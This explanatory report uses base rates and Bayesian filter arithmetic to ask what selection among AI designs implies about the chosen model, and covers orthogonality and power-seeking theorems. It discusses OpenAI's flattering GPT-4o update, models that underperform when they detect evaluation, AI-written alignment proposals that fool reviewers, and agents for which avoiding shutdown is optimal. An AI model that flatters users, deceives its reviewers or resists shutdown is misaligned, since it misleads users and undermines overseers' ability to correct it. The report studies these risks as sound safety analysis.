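# What selection among competing AI designs tells us about the design that is chosen

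## What does it mean to select among AI designs?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system in use today is one of a very large number that its developer could have built. Engineers chose its general layout, an automatic training procedure set the numbers inside it, testers approved it, and customers kept paying for it. Each of these steps favoured some systems over others. AI safety researchers often try to work out from what the steps favour whether the system is likely to be honest, to have stable goals of its own, or to seek power.

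They argue this way partly because AI systems are hard to examine directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, warns that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. It also describes an "evaluation gap": a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards. If neither inspection nor testing settles what a system is like, knowing the process that produced it provides further evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on what else the process could have produced.

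### Designs, candidates and rivals

A design is one specific AI system that somebody could build, including everything that fixes its behaviour. Most current systems use a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Training, not a programmer, sets the weights. Two networks with identical code and different weights are therefore two designs, and one may give honest answers where the other gives deceptive ones. There are too many possible designs to list. Leading models have billions of weights, and even a toy network with 300 weights, each with only two possible values, has 2<sup>300</sup> settings. That is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

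Most possible designs will never turn up, so this report uses "candidate" for a design that the selection process could produce or consider. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on how training might produce networks that run searches of their own, says that training in small steps will find such a network only if it performs well and can be reached by a path along which performance rises at more or less every step. A design that performs very well is therefore not a candidate for these training methods if they could reach it only through a long series of worse designs.

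The base rate of a property is the share of candidates that have it before selection, with each candidate weighted by how likely the process is to produce it. Suppose a training procedure can end in only three designs, one honest and two dishonest, and 90% of runs end in the honest one. The base rate of honesty is then 90%, although only a third of the designs are honest. The two dishonest designs are rivals, meaning candidates that lack the property and compete with those that have it.

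A filter is any step that lets some candidates through more often than others. *Selection vs Control* treats the filter as the most basic kind of selection, and a fairly weak one because it acts only once. Natural selection is far more powerful because it repeats. In the essay's fuller account, a selection process repeatedly constructs a possibility and gets feedback on how good it is, then outputs a single choice. By contrast, a heat-seeking missile uses feedback to steer along a single path. An observer can compare a selection process's final choice with a random draw from the same options, and the base rate describes what that draw would look like.

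### Who or what does the selecting

Selection usually begins when a person chooses an architecture, the general plan of a network's units and connections. Most leading models use the transformer, which has a mechanism for concentrating on the most relevant parts of the input. The architecture doesn't determine the weights, so the designer has chosen a family of designs. The choice may also change how likely a network is to have properties the designer never thought about. For instance, *Risks from Learned Optimization* conjectures that architecture significantly affects whether a network ends up running an internal search, and that penalizing running time would push training towards ready-made rules of thumb instead.

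Gradient descent then sets the weights. It measures the network's error on some examples, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes the changes and repeats. The first long stage is pretraining. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the weights start at random values and the network then trains on large bodies of text. The network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes versions in which it fills in tokens missing from a passage instead. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

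*Selection vs Control* counts local search such as gradient descent as selection, even though gradient descent repeatedly revises one network rather than comparing finished ones. It does so because every setting of the weights remains available, although the procedure considers only near neighbours of the current setting. The starting point and the route therefore both affect which candidates turn up, and how often.

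Reinforcement learning comes later and adjusts the model's behaviour. The model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained on people's rankings of responses. In mathematics and coding, it may instead come from an automatic check of the answer. When the score depends only on the response, two candidates that give the same responses earn the same reward, even if they work differently inside.

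The developer also runs evaluations, which give the model a set of tasks and score the results, and uses the scores to decide whether to release the model, train it further or drop it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests what it calls a "model candidate". Automatic tests cover skills such as mathematics and coding, in-house experts spend time talking to the model, and safety evaluations can block the launch. The company then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new model, and looks at their ratings and habits. OpenAI describes its automatic tests as a proxy for usefulness. A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for the property the selector wants.

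OpenAI published this account because its launch process had approved the wrong model. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update within days. The automatic tests had looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went with the positive results. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, and the user trial may well have favoured it. OpenAI also thought that training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, had weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

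Developers now test models more broadly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing and on whether the model recognises when it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification, so they often revise a model that fails a test rather than discard it.

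Customers and competing firms keep selecting among models after release. Users stay with some models and abandon others, and developers use their feedback to make updates. Competition also affects the developers. According to the same assessment, the pace of development can pressure them to put speed ahead of risk management. A successful model's behavior can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

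No AI system yet designs its own successor alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 describes AI agents that write code and run experiments for AI companies, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. At Google DeepMind, AI systems help design architectures, tune settings and generate training data for their successors, according to an interview with the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

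Anthropic has tested how well Claude chooses what to try next, which is the part of this work closest to selection. The company took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and had a separate Claude judge whether the model or the human had suggested the better next step. The best model of April 2026 won 64% of the comparisons, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. This shows improvement at a kind of decision that helps determine which designs get built. Because Anthropic picked moments at which the human had chosen badly, the result does not show that Claude makes these decisions better than its researchers in general.

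### Possible, common and probable

Three claims about selection are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that a design with some property is possible, that most candidates have the property, and that the selected design probably has it.

If a laboratory deliberately builds a model that behaves well in tests and badly outside them, it shows that such models can exist, but it learns very little about how often ordinary training would produce one.

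Even if most candidates have a property, the one selected may not. For example, nearly all possible settings of a language model's weights produce gibberish, but the models that companies sell do not, because training moves away from those settings. The proportion of candidates with a property, or base rate, also depends on the selection step, since the survivors of one step are the candidates for the next. Testing selects among models that have already been trained, and hardly any of those produce gibberish. Anyone who quotes a base rate therefore has to specify the step.

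A property can also be rare among possible designs but almost certain to appear in the selected one. *Mind design space*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, points out that we can safely assume a human stranger has emotions such as happiness and anger, senses such as sight and hearing, and a language. We can expect these features without believing that most possible minds have them, because we know that they come from the pressures of our ancestors' environment.

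### A thousand candidates

The likely properties of the selected design depend on both the base rate and the filter, which is easiest to see by counting. Suppose a developer has 1,000 equally likely candidates, and 10 of them have a property it wants, such as being honest even when a lie would go unnoticed. The developer also has a good test, which passes 9 in 10 of the honest candidates and only 1 in 10 of the rest.

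| | Honest candidates | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10 | 990 |
| Pass | 9 | 99 |
| Fail | 1 | 891 |

Of the 108 candidates that pass, 9 are honest, so a developer that releases one of the 108 at random has about an 8% chance of releasing an honest one.

The test is sound. It removed 891 rivals and lost one honest candidate. Its filter strength, which is how many times likelier a candidate with the property is to pass than one without it, is 9. Researchers sometimes count selection in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. A filter strength of 8 is three bits, so this test provides slightly more than three. But rivals outnumbered honest candidates 99 to 1 before the test, so a ninefold filter still left them ahead 11 to 1. It is easy to mistake the 90% pass rate of honest candidates for the chance that a candidate that passes is honest, which is only 1 in 12.

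If 100 of the thousand candidates were honest and the test were the same, 90 honest candidates and 90 rivals would pass, so a survivor would be honest half the time. A weaker test raises the probability of honesty much less. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on testing for AI systems with unintended goals, gives an example in which 1% of models are well-behaved and those models are only twice as likely as the others to pass. A model that passes then has a 2% chance of being well-behaved. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the result in every such case.

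The same arithmetic applies to a property that nobody wants. Suppose the 10 unusual candidates are flatterers, and the filter is a user trial that passes 9 in 10 of them and 1 in 10 of the others. The trial makes flattery about eight times as common as before, but most of the survivors are still not flatterers. Showing that training or the market rewards a trait is therefore not enough to show that the winner will probably have it.

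Real developers do not have the table. They can estimate the pass rates roughly by testing models whose character they already know. The 10 and the 990 are harder to estimate, because nobody can list every possible candidate and inspect it, and much of the disagreement about what to expect of AI systems is over those two numbers. They stop mattering only if no candidate without the property can pass. Every survivor then has the property, whether 10 candidates had it at the start or 900. A selection theorem is a proof that any design that does well by some measure must have a certain structure. Such a theorem would show that only designs with that structure can pass, to the extent that its assumptions hold for the system in question.

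## When do many rivals outweigh a strong filter?

The developer with 1,000 candidates had a sound test but only a 1 in 12 chance of releasing an honest model, because rivals outnumbered honest candidates 99 to 1. Multiplying the starting odds by the strength of the test gives the odds of releasing an honest model. The same calculation shows how strong the test would have had to be to make that outcome likely.

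### The odds rule

Odds compare the number of candidates that have a property with the number that lack it. If 10 candidates are honest and their 990 rivals are not, the odds of honesty are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so odds of 1 to 99 are a probability of 1 in 100.

Suppose there are M candidates and a share p of them have the property. The filter passes a fraction a of those candidates and a fraction b of the rivals. The survivors are then paM candidates with the property and (1 − p)bM rivals. Dividing one number by the other cancels M:

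odds after selection = p/(1 − p) × a/b

Here p/(1 − p) is the odds before selection and a/b is the filter strength, so the odds after selection are their product. This is the odds form of Bayes' rule. In the developer's case, the odds after selection are 1/99 × 9 = 1/11, or 1 chance in 12.

A test's strength depends only on the ratio of the pass rates for honest candidates and rivals. A test that passes 9% of honest candidates and 1% of rivals is as strong as one that passes 90% and 10%, though it leaves a tenth as many survivors. Once a test passes most honest candidates, it can become much stronger only by failing more rivals. If the developer's test passed every honest candidate instead of 9 in 10, its strength would rise from 9 to 10, whereas passing 5% of rivals instead of 10% would double its strength to 18.

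Rivals usually differ in how easily they pass, so it helps to have a version of the rule for many kinds of candidate. Give each kind a weight w, which is its share of the candidates before selection, and a pass rate q. The share of survivors that belong to kind k is

w<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub> / (w<sub>1</sub>q<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>q<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>q<sub>3</sub> + …)

Suppose 1,000 small networks are trained to add numbers. Fifty have learned a general method, 150 have memorised the practice questions, and 800 have learned nothing useful. The test reuses many of the practice questions.

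| Kind of network | Before the test | Pass rate | Survivors | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to add | 50 | 90% | 45 | 31% |
| Memorised answers | 150 | 60% | 90 | 63% |
| Learned nothing useful | 800 | 1% | 8 | 6% |

A network that can add is 90 times as likely to pass this test as one that has learned nothing, but only 1.5 times as likely as a memoriser. The test's strength against all the rivals together is about 9, but this figure also depends on the mix of rivals. With 75 memorisers and 875 useless networks, it would be about 16. A developer who measures a test's strength on one collection of models can therefore get a very different result for the same test on another.

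### How strong is strong enough?

If one kind of candidate faces N rival kinds, and every kind has the same weight, its odds before selection are 1 to N. A filter of strength F that favours it changes those odds to F to N, so it becomes more likely than not only if F is greater than N. In bits, the filter has to supply more than log<sub>2</sub> N, the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to N.

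Even odds require about 10 bits with a thousand rivals, about 20 with a million and about 30 with a billion, so multiplying the rivals by a thousand adds only about 10 bits. Raising the probability from 50% to 99% takes less than 7 more bits, however many rivals there are, because 99% means odds of 99 to 1.

The result here depends heavily on the equal weights. If the favoured kind starts with half the total weight and a thousand rivals share the other half, the odds are even before any filter acts. Some arguments rely on equal weights because nothing seems to favour one design over another (the principle of indifference), and that step needs its own defence.

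Selecting for a rare property also means rejecting nearly every candidate. *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, mentions in passing the general limit that each bit of information can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the hypotheses under consideration. Likewise, a filter that passes half of all candidates can at most double the share that have some property, even if every candidate with the property passes. To raise a property from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, a filter has to reject at least 998 of every 1,000 candidates. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, and no developer trains a thousand of them to discard 998. If the property is that rare before training, most of the selection has to happen during training, and later tests can add only a little.

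### Adding a second filter

Suppose one favoured kind of candidate faces 1,000 equally weighted rivals. The favoured kind always passes a certain test, and each rival has a 1% chance of passing, so the filter strength is 100. On average, 10 rivals pass. The odds that a passing candidate is of the favoured kind are therefore 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

A second test of the same strength greatly improves the odds if it is independent of the first, meaning that a rival's success on one test doesn't affect its chance of passing the other. Each of the 10 surviving rivals again has a 1% chance of passing, which leaves an average of 0.1 rivals. The odds are now 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. In bits, each test supplies about 6.6 and a thousand rivals call for about 10, so one test is not enough and two are more than enough.

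Repeating the test does nothing if 10 of the 1,000 rivals always pass and the other 990 never do, instead of each having a 1% chance. The average pass rate is still 1%, the filter strength is still 100, and the probability after one test is still 9%. But the probability stays at 9% after further tests, because the same 10 rivals pass every time.

A developer who knows only that 1% of rivals pass cannot tell these two situations apart. Retesting can help if the developer has some models already known to be rivals. Repeating the test is worthwhile if the rivals that passed once mostly fail the second time, since this shows that passing depends largely on luck, but not if they keep passing.

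Most cases will lie in between. Suppose 5 rivals always pass and the other 995 each have a 0.5% chance of passing each test. After the first test, the probability of the favoured kind is again about 9%. The second test removes nearly all the rivals that passed by luck, which raises the probability to just under 17%, or about 1 in 6. Further tests barely change it, because they cannot remove the 5 rivals that always pass.

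A huge number of rivals matters only to the extent that they can pass the test. Adding a million more rivals that never pass would make the favoured kind about a thousand times rarer before selection, but it would also make the measured filter strength about a thousand times greater, so the probability after the test would still be 9%.

How much a second filter adds therefore depends on how it treats the rivals that survive the first. Suppose a second test stops 9 of the 10 rivals that always pass the first test, but passes half of the other 990. Used on the original thousand, it has a strength of only about 2. Used after the first test, it has a strength of 10, because the first test has already removed the rivals that the second is bad at catching. The odds improve from 1:10 to 1:1. Repeating the first test would not have improved them, because the same 10 rivals would pass every time.

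OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update passed both the automatic tests and the user trial, but neither was likely to stop a flattering model, so passing the second added little protection. The expert testers were the filter most likely to fail on different rivals from the other two, and the company overruled them.

Each extra filter may also reject some good candidates. Five independent tests that each pass 90% of the good candidates will together pass only 59% of them. A selector who uses many tests may therefore need to start with a larger pool.

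### Drawing more candidates

It is tempting to think that a larger pool makes a good outcome likelier simply because it contains more good candidates. Under a pass-or-fail filter it also contains more rivals, in the same proportion. Ten thousand candidates with the developer's 1% rate of honesty would include 100 honest ones, of which 90 would pass, along with 990 rivals. A survivor picked at random would still have a 1 in 12 chance of being honest. (The result is different if the selector picks the highest scorer rather than any candidate that passes.)

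A larger pool is more likely to contain a good candidate. If a share s of candidates are good, the chance that n independent draws include at least one is 1 − (1 − s)<sup>n</sup>. If s is 1 in 1,000, that chance is just under 10% for a hundred draws, 63% for a thousand, and 95% for three thousand. When good candidates are this rare, a small pool usually contains none, so even a perfect test can't select one.

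Pool size and filter strength interact, because a larger pool lets the selector use a harsher test. A test might pass 1 in 10 good candidates but only 1 in 10,000 rivals. The ratio of those pass rates gives it a strength of 1,000, enough to bring a property with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 to about even odds. With a hundred candidates, there would be a 98% chance that none passed. With ten thousand, one good candidate and one rival would pass on average. The extra candidates improve the odds only by making such a harsh test practical.

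### Persuasive proposals and correct ones

A dispute from 2022 shows how much can depend on these calculations. In March of that year, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, published *Alignment MVP* on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike suggested that people need not solve the whole problem themselves, but could aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned well enough to help them find better solutions. A later post, *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, describes automating safety research as the main plan of many AI companies.

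In the comments on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum page that links to Leike's post, a critic objected that optimising for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also encourages strategies that fool the reviewer. Another comment illustrated the objection with numbers. There are 2<sup>10,000</sup> strings of 10,000 zeros and ones, each long enough to hold about 200 words of plain text. Perhaps 2<sup>1,000</sup> of them are coherent English. Of those, 2<sup>200</sup> are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2<sup>100</sup> are proposals that would work.

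These candidates are documents rather than AI designs, but the arithmetic is the same. A promising proposal picked at random has a 1 in 2<sup>100</sup> chance of being correct (about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>). An AI system that selects proposals for their appearance would therefore need another 100 bits of selection for correctness. More selection for appearance would not help, because all 2<sup>200</sup> promising proposals already pass that filter, like the 10 rivals that pass the same test every time.

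The figures are illustrative, and nobody has counted the proposals. The comment pointed out that people trying to find the truth produce only a tiny part of the 2<sup>200</sup> persuasive proposals, and that most of what they produce is correct. In terms of weights, their way of working makes each correct proposal far more likely to turn up than each wrong one. The comment therefore did not conclude that the missing bits are out of reach. In this example, writing coherent English instead of random characters already supplies 9,000 bits, so the 100 more needed for a factor of 2<sup>100</sup> are few by comparison. The difficulty is finding a process or a check that separates correct proposals from merely convincing ones.

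One participant asked whether the 2<sup>200</sup> proposals would survive a week's study by a top researcher or only a brief check during training. The answer was that the number of persuasive proposals would probably shrink as the imagined reviewer took longer, and it included guesses for several review times. Subtracting the 100 bits for the correct proposals from each guess, measured in bits, gives the amount of selection still missing.

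| Reviewer's effort | Persuasive proposals | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Check during training | 2<sup>300</sup> | 200 |
| One day | 2<sup>250</sup> | 150 |
| One month | 2<sup>200</sup> | 100 |
| Five years | 2<sup>150</sup> | 50 |

On these guesses, careful review is an extremely strong filter. Five years of thought provide 150 bits more than a check in the training loop. Even after those five years, a random persuasive proposal has odds of only 1 to 2<sup>50</sup>, about one in a quadrillion.

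A more general argument in the thread doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Of all possible ten-page documents, only some would seem like good alignment proposals to a human reviewer. Requiring that a proposal also *be* good adds another complicated constraint. The argument is that in a space with very many dimensions, any constraint that isn't simple shrinks the number of possibilities exponentially. For example, if a good proposal must meet 100 separate requirements, and half of the persuasive documents meet each one independently of the others, then only 1 in 2<sup>100</sup> persuasive documents is good.

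Independence matters as much here as it did for tests. If documents that look good to the reviewer are nearly always good, the extra constraint removes almost nothing. For example, a formal proof that a reliable proof-checking program accepts is nearly always correct. We can't infer from the number of dimensions how often alignment research that looks good is good.

A respondent objected that this argument applies just as well to human authors. If a person writes something that looks like good alignment work, the same count implies that it is almost certainly persuasive and wrong, which the respondent thought was "kind of true and kind of not true". The respondent thought it would be more informative to consider delegating the work to sociopathic humans, or to humans with somewhat different strengths. The argument also treated help for the reviewer as making little difference. The respondent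 thought that if the count comes out the same however capable the human is, it no longer reflects the considerations that matter.

The answer was that human authors have an advantage the count leaves out. People who write their own proposals can observe the thinking that produced them, which gives them many bits of information and lets them trust the process as well as the result. Some people can also show an audience how they reached a conclusion, and humans find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a finished document. An AI system's thinking is likely to be very different from ours, so faking reasoning that humans can follow may be easier for it than actually reasoning that way. On this view, the reviewer's intelligence still isn't a key consideration.

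The respondent held that people's ability to evaluate claims about alignment "absolutely determines" whether delegating the work is easier than doing it. The argument that evaluation is no easier than generation unless the evaluator is almost perfect seemed obviously wrong to the respondent. The other side agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

The odds rule explains how both positions can seem obvious. If the shortfall is 100 bits, a reviewer who improves by 93 bits still leaves the probability of a correct proposal below 1%. The next 13 or so bits raise it from about 1% to about 99%. So when a proposal is drawn at random from everything persuasive, better reviewing makes no visible difference until it is nearly perfect. But the reviewer's skill matters a great deal if the process that generates proposals has already removed most of the shortfall. If one in eleven of its persuasive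 proposals is correct, the odds start at 1 to 10, and a reviewer with a filter strength of 100, less than 7 bits, raises the probability to 91%.

The dispute is therefore about what produces the proposals. Several participants distinguished a system trained on reviewers' approval from one trained to imitate existing research. One noted that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody is likely to have selected them for looking secure while being insecure. Training on approval does favour such proposals, because it makes whatever reviewers like more common, including what they like by mistake. Another comment in *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that a model which only predicts the next word isn't optimising to impress reviewers, although training it on its own output could create that incentive.

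Imitation limits the damage, but it may also limit the benefit. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises a worry of two critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI to do alignment research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so a system that learns from them may repeat their bad ideas. An imitator's proposals would be about as likely to be correct as those of the people it copies, which helps only if their work is correct often enough for review to filter out the mistakes.

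Participants also disagreed about how strong a filter review can be. One argued that in mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising a good answer is often far easier than finding one, and that alignment lies somewhere between those subjects and fields that rest on complicated judgements. The opposing view was that checking is easy in technical subjects only where researchers have already found robust definitions of what they are looking for, and that alignment has none yet. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that the main difference between his outlook and that of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy. He reasoned that if it is, delegation is workable in some deep and general sense.

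Cryptography provided the best test case in the thread. One participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning to recognise a good cryptosystem, which meant discovering the kinds of attack that a design has to withstand. Even now nobody can prove that AES is secure. The opposing participant still thought it clear that recognising a good system, or a successful attack, is easier than inventing one. Both can be right, because a filter that took decades of work to build may be easy to apply. For alignment, much of the work of building the filter might remain to be done before anyone could safely accept an AI system's proposals.

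Leike conceded part of the objection, agreeing that it would eventually be very hard for humans to tell good AI-generated proposals from those that only look good, and that without help people would probably accept some bad ones. Rejecting good proposals is less serious, because more computing power can generate others, and this is a reason to use a harsh test and a large pool. Leike put more hope in giving reviewers AI assistants that find flaws humans would miss, and also argued in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that evaluation should be easier than generation and that AI help should make it easier still. How much such an assistant adds depends on which bad proposals it catches, and one that learned what to look for from the same reviewers may miss those that already fool them.

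## Does the variety of possible AI designs tell us what to expect of one?

The odds rule needs a base rate, which most arguments from the variety of possible AI designs don't supply. They show only that an AI system with goals alien to us could exist, not that a given system will probably have such goals. A few theorems do support conclusions about most possible goals, but only with an assumption about where an AI system's goals come from.

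### Two to the trillionth power

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that "What will Artificial Intelligences be like?" is a trick question because it assumes that AI systems form a natural class. Humans form one because we all share the same brain architecture, but two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a human is to a petunia.

Yudkowsky then considered only the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, of which there could be about 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup>. A claim about all of them, such as "every AI will want to survive", has that many chances to be false, because a single exception refutes it. A claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. He therefore advised against saying either that all minds do something or that none do.

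These "chances" are cases to check, and their number isn't a probability. If nothing can travel faster than light, no mind can send a signal faster than light, however many minds there are. One mind is enough to make an existence claim true, so even when the claim is true, the share of minds with the property could be anything from 1 in 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> to 100%.

A later version of the argument, Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, counts a billion yes-or-no design choices instead. It adds that we can still think about what most designs have in common, and that if most have a property we dislike, we may be able to find an unusual design without it. This helps an engineer who can choose the design much more than it helps someone forecasting what other people's training runs will produce.

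### Almost any goal

One argument for the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that the range of possible AI designs is so large. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The standard example is a superintelligent AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

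Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that at least one possible AI design is a paperclip maximiser. The strong form is that such a design need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip, we could work out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same problem and could reason about it just as well.

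Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* points out that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be unintelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and one that needs five years to check its goal can't function. Armstrong sets such cases aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. Anyone who denies this must believe that, for some goal, even a highly motivated society with a million years and huge resources could not build an efficient system to pursue it.

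We can't infer from any of this how likely a given design is. As Jessica Taylor observes, an agent might exist for every pairing of goal and intelligence even though some pairings are much more natural and statistically likely than others. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis doesn't give us a probability either, because it is about how hard a design is to build, not how often people build it. A chess program that tries to lose is about as easy to write as one that tries to win, but nearly all chess programs try to win.

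If the thesis is true, a developer who fails to build a benevolent AI can't count on intelligence alone to make it benevolent. This removes one reason to expect a high base rate of benevolence, but it doesn't show that the base rate is low.

### What a vast space can exclude

The space of possible minds can be vast and still not contain a mind with a particular goal. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, compared arguing from the size of that space to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. No integer does, although there are infinitely many. Geraschenko's example for minds was circular preferences, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Defenders of orthogonality told Geraschenko that powerful agents can't have such preferences, yet the number of possible minds supports the existence of such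 agents as much as it supports the existence of a paperclip maximiser. Further theorems might exclude other goals.

If "any goal" means any goal that a powerful agent can have, the thesis is a tautology. Geraschenko thought the thesis was probably false if the phrase means any goal that our present understanding of intelligence has not ruled out.

Yudkowsky conceded in reply that anyone who treated the size of the space as a complete argument would be "proving much too much, like circular preferences". He meant it to weaken the intuition that AI is a strange new species whose wants we can guess. Completing the case required other arguments, such as the argument that a paperclip maximiser would refuse to change its goal because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky also thought that excluding circular preferences made no practical difference, since a friendly AI and a paperclip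 maximiser should both still be possible. Geraschenko agreed that it is unreasonable to think all AI systems must end up with the same goals, but replied that this isn't the only alternative to orthogonality.

How a theorem affects a forecast depends on which goals it rules out. If it ruled out half of the dangerous goals and half of the harmless ones, weighted by probability, the odds of a dangerous goal versus a harmless one would stay the same.

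### The goals that people build and competition keeps

Other critics of the thesis object that a superintelligent AI will not be a random sample from the space of possible minds, because people will have to develop it over many years and will pay for designs that are useful and achievable. Its goals will therefore probably derive from those of its makers, and will most likely involve profit and service to humans. Defenders answer that this is evidence about how people develop AI, and that we still cannot infer an AI's goals from its intelligence alone.

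Both sides can be right. The objection is about how likely each design is to be chosen, and it implies that nearly all of the possible minds Yudkowsky describes have a probability close to zero. That undermines any argument that an AI will have alien goals because the space of possible minds is so large. But the designs that remain may still be unsafe, because companies select whatever seems to please customers, as OpenAI found with its flattering GPT-4o update.

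*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues from biology that a complete separation of intelligence from values is highly unrealistic, as is the paperclip scenario. The argument is that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is good evidence about evolved minds, but it applies to AI only to the extent that training ties what a system learns to what it values in a similar way.

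*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, draws on the philosopher Nick Land to argue that competition would remove crude goals. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality. But it argues that it would take effort for the maximiser to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changed, to keep treating paperclips as its ultimate goal after discovering that the goal was an accident of training, and to resist changes that would make its motives more adaptive. The essay therefore predicts that such a system would lose to rivals that value intelligence and open options for their own sake, though not that those rivals would be kind to us.

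The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can do science and gather resources in order to make more paperclips. If it does so as well as its rivals, competition won't favour either. The essay grants that curiosity need not be a final goal, but argues that motives must also survive reflection and surprises, and that a crude goal is a handicap there. Its conclusion then depends on how large the handicap is, which it does not estimate.

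The essay says the real crux is that a system with a crude goal might win once and then suppress all competition. It answers that keeping control would remain a brutally hard intellectual problem. That may be so, but with no rivals left to exploit its inefficiency, the winner may make fewer paperclips and still keep its position.

One reader pointed out that ants are enormously successful, and that easy copying might favour swarms of simple, fast-changing AI agents over very intelligent ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Another reader had trouble making the claim concrete enough to bet on. A third thought the claim ruled out only extremely powerful minds with extremely dull goals and had no implications for alignment. The essay does list observations that would count against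 the claim, including increasingly capable models that perfectly preserve their training targets through major changes in how they represent the world.

### What would most goals have in common?

The variety of possible designs would be much more informative if most goals led to the same behaviour, since we could then predict the behaviour without knowing the goal. Bostrom and others have argued that survival and resources are useful for a wide range of final goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned part of this idea into a theorem.

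They modelled an agent that moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Suppose the agent comes to a junction. The left path leads to one final outcome, and the right path leads to a room from which it can reach any of three others. Only the reward of the final outcome counts.

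Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on the left outcome in 6 of these and on one of the three on the right in 18, so going right is optimal in three-quarters of the assignments. If the left outcome is being shut down, avoiding shutdown is optimal in those same assignments. With 99 outcomes on the right instead of three, it is optimal in 99% of assignments.

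The general theorem compares whole futures instead of single outcomes. Suppose we can rename some states so that every future available on the left matches one available on the right. Then, with certain conditions on which states the agent can reach later, going right is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as going left. Turner and colleagues also defined the power of a state s:

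Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the part it gets for being in s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The average is over possible reward functions, so a state has high power if an agent there could do well under many of them.

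The counting argument doesn't depend on AI systems being optimal, which real ones rarely are. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from the video game Pac-Man. A ghost that would kill the player is on one side, and a cherry and an apple are on the other. For every assignment of values that makes death the best outcome, swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's gives two assignments that make survival best.

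More generally, if each setting of an agent that leads to outcome A can be paired with n settings that lead to B, with no setting used twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. This holds for any decision-making method that such swaps can redirect from A to B, including many poor methods, but not for an agent that goes left whatever its settings.

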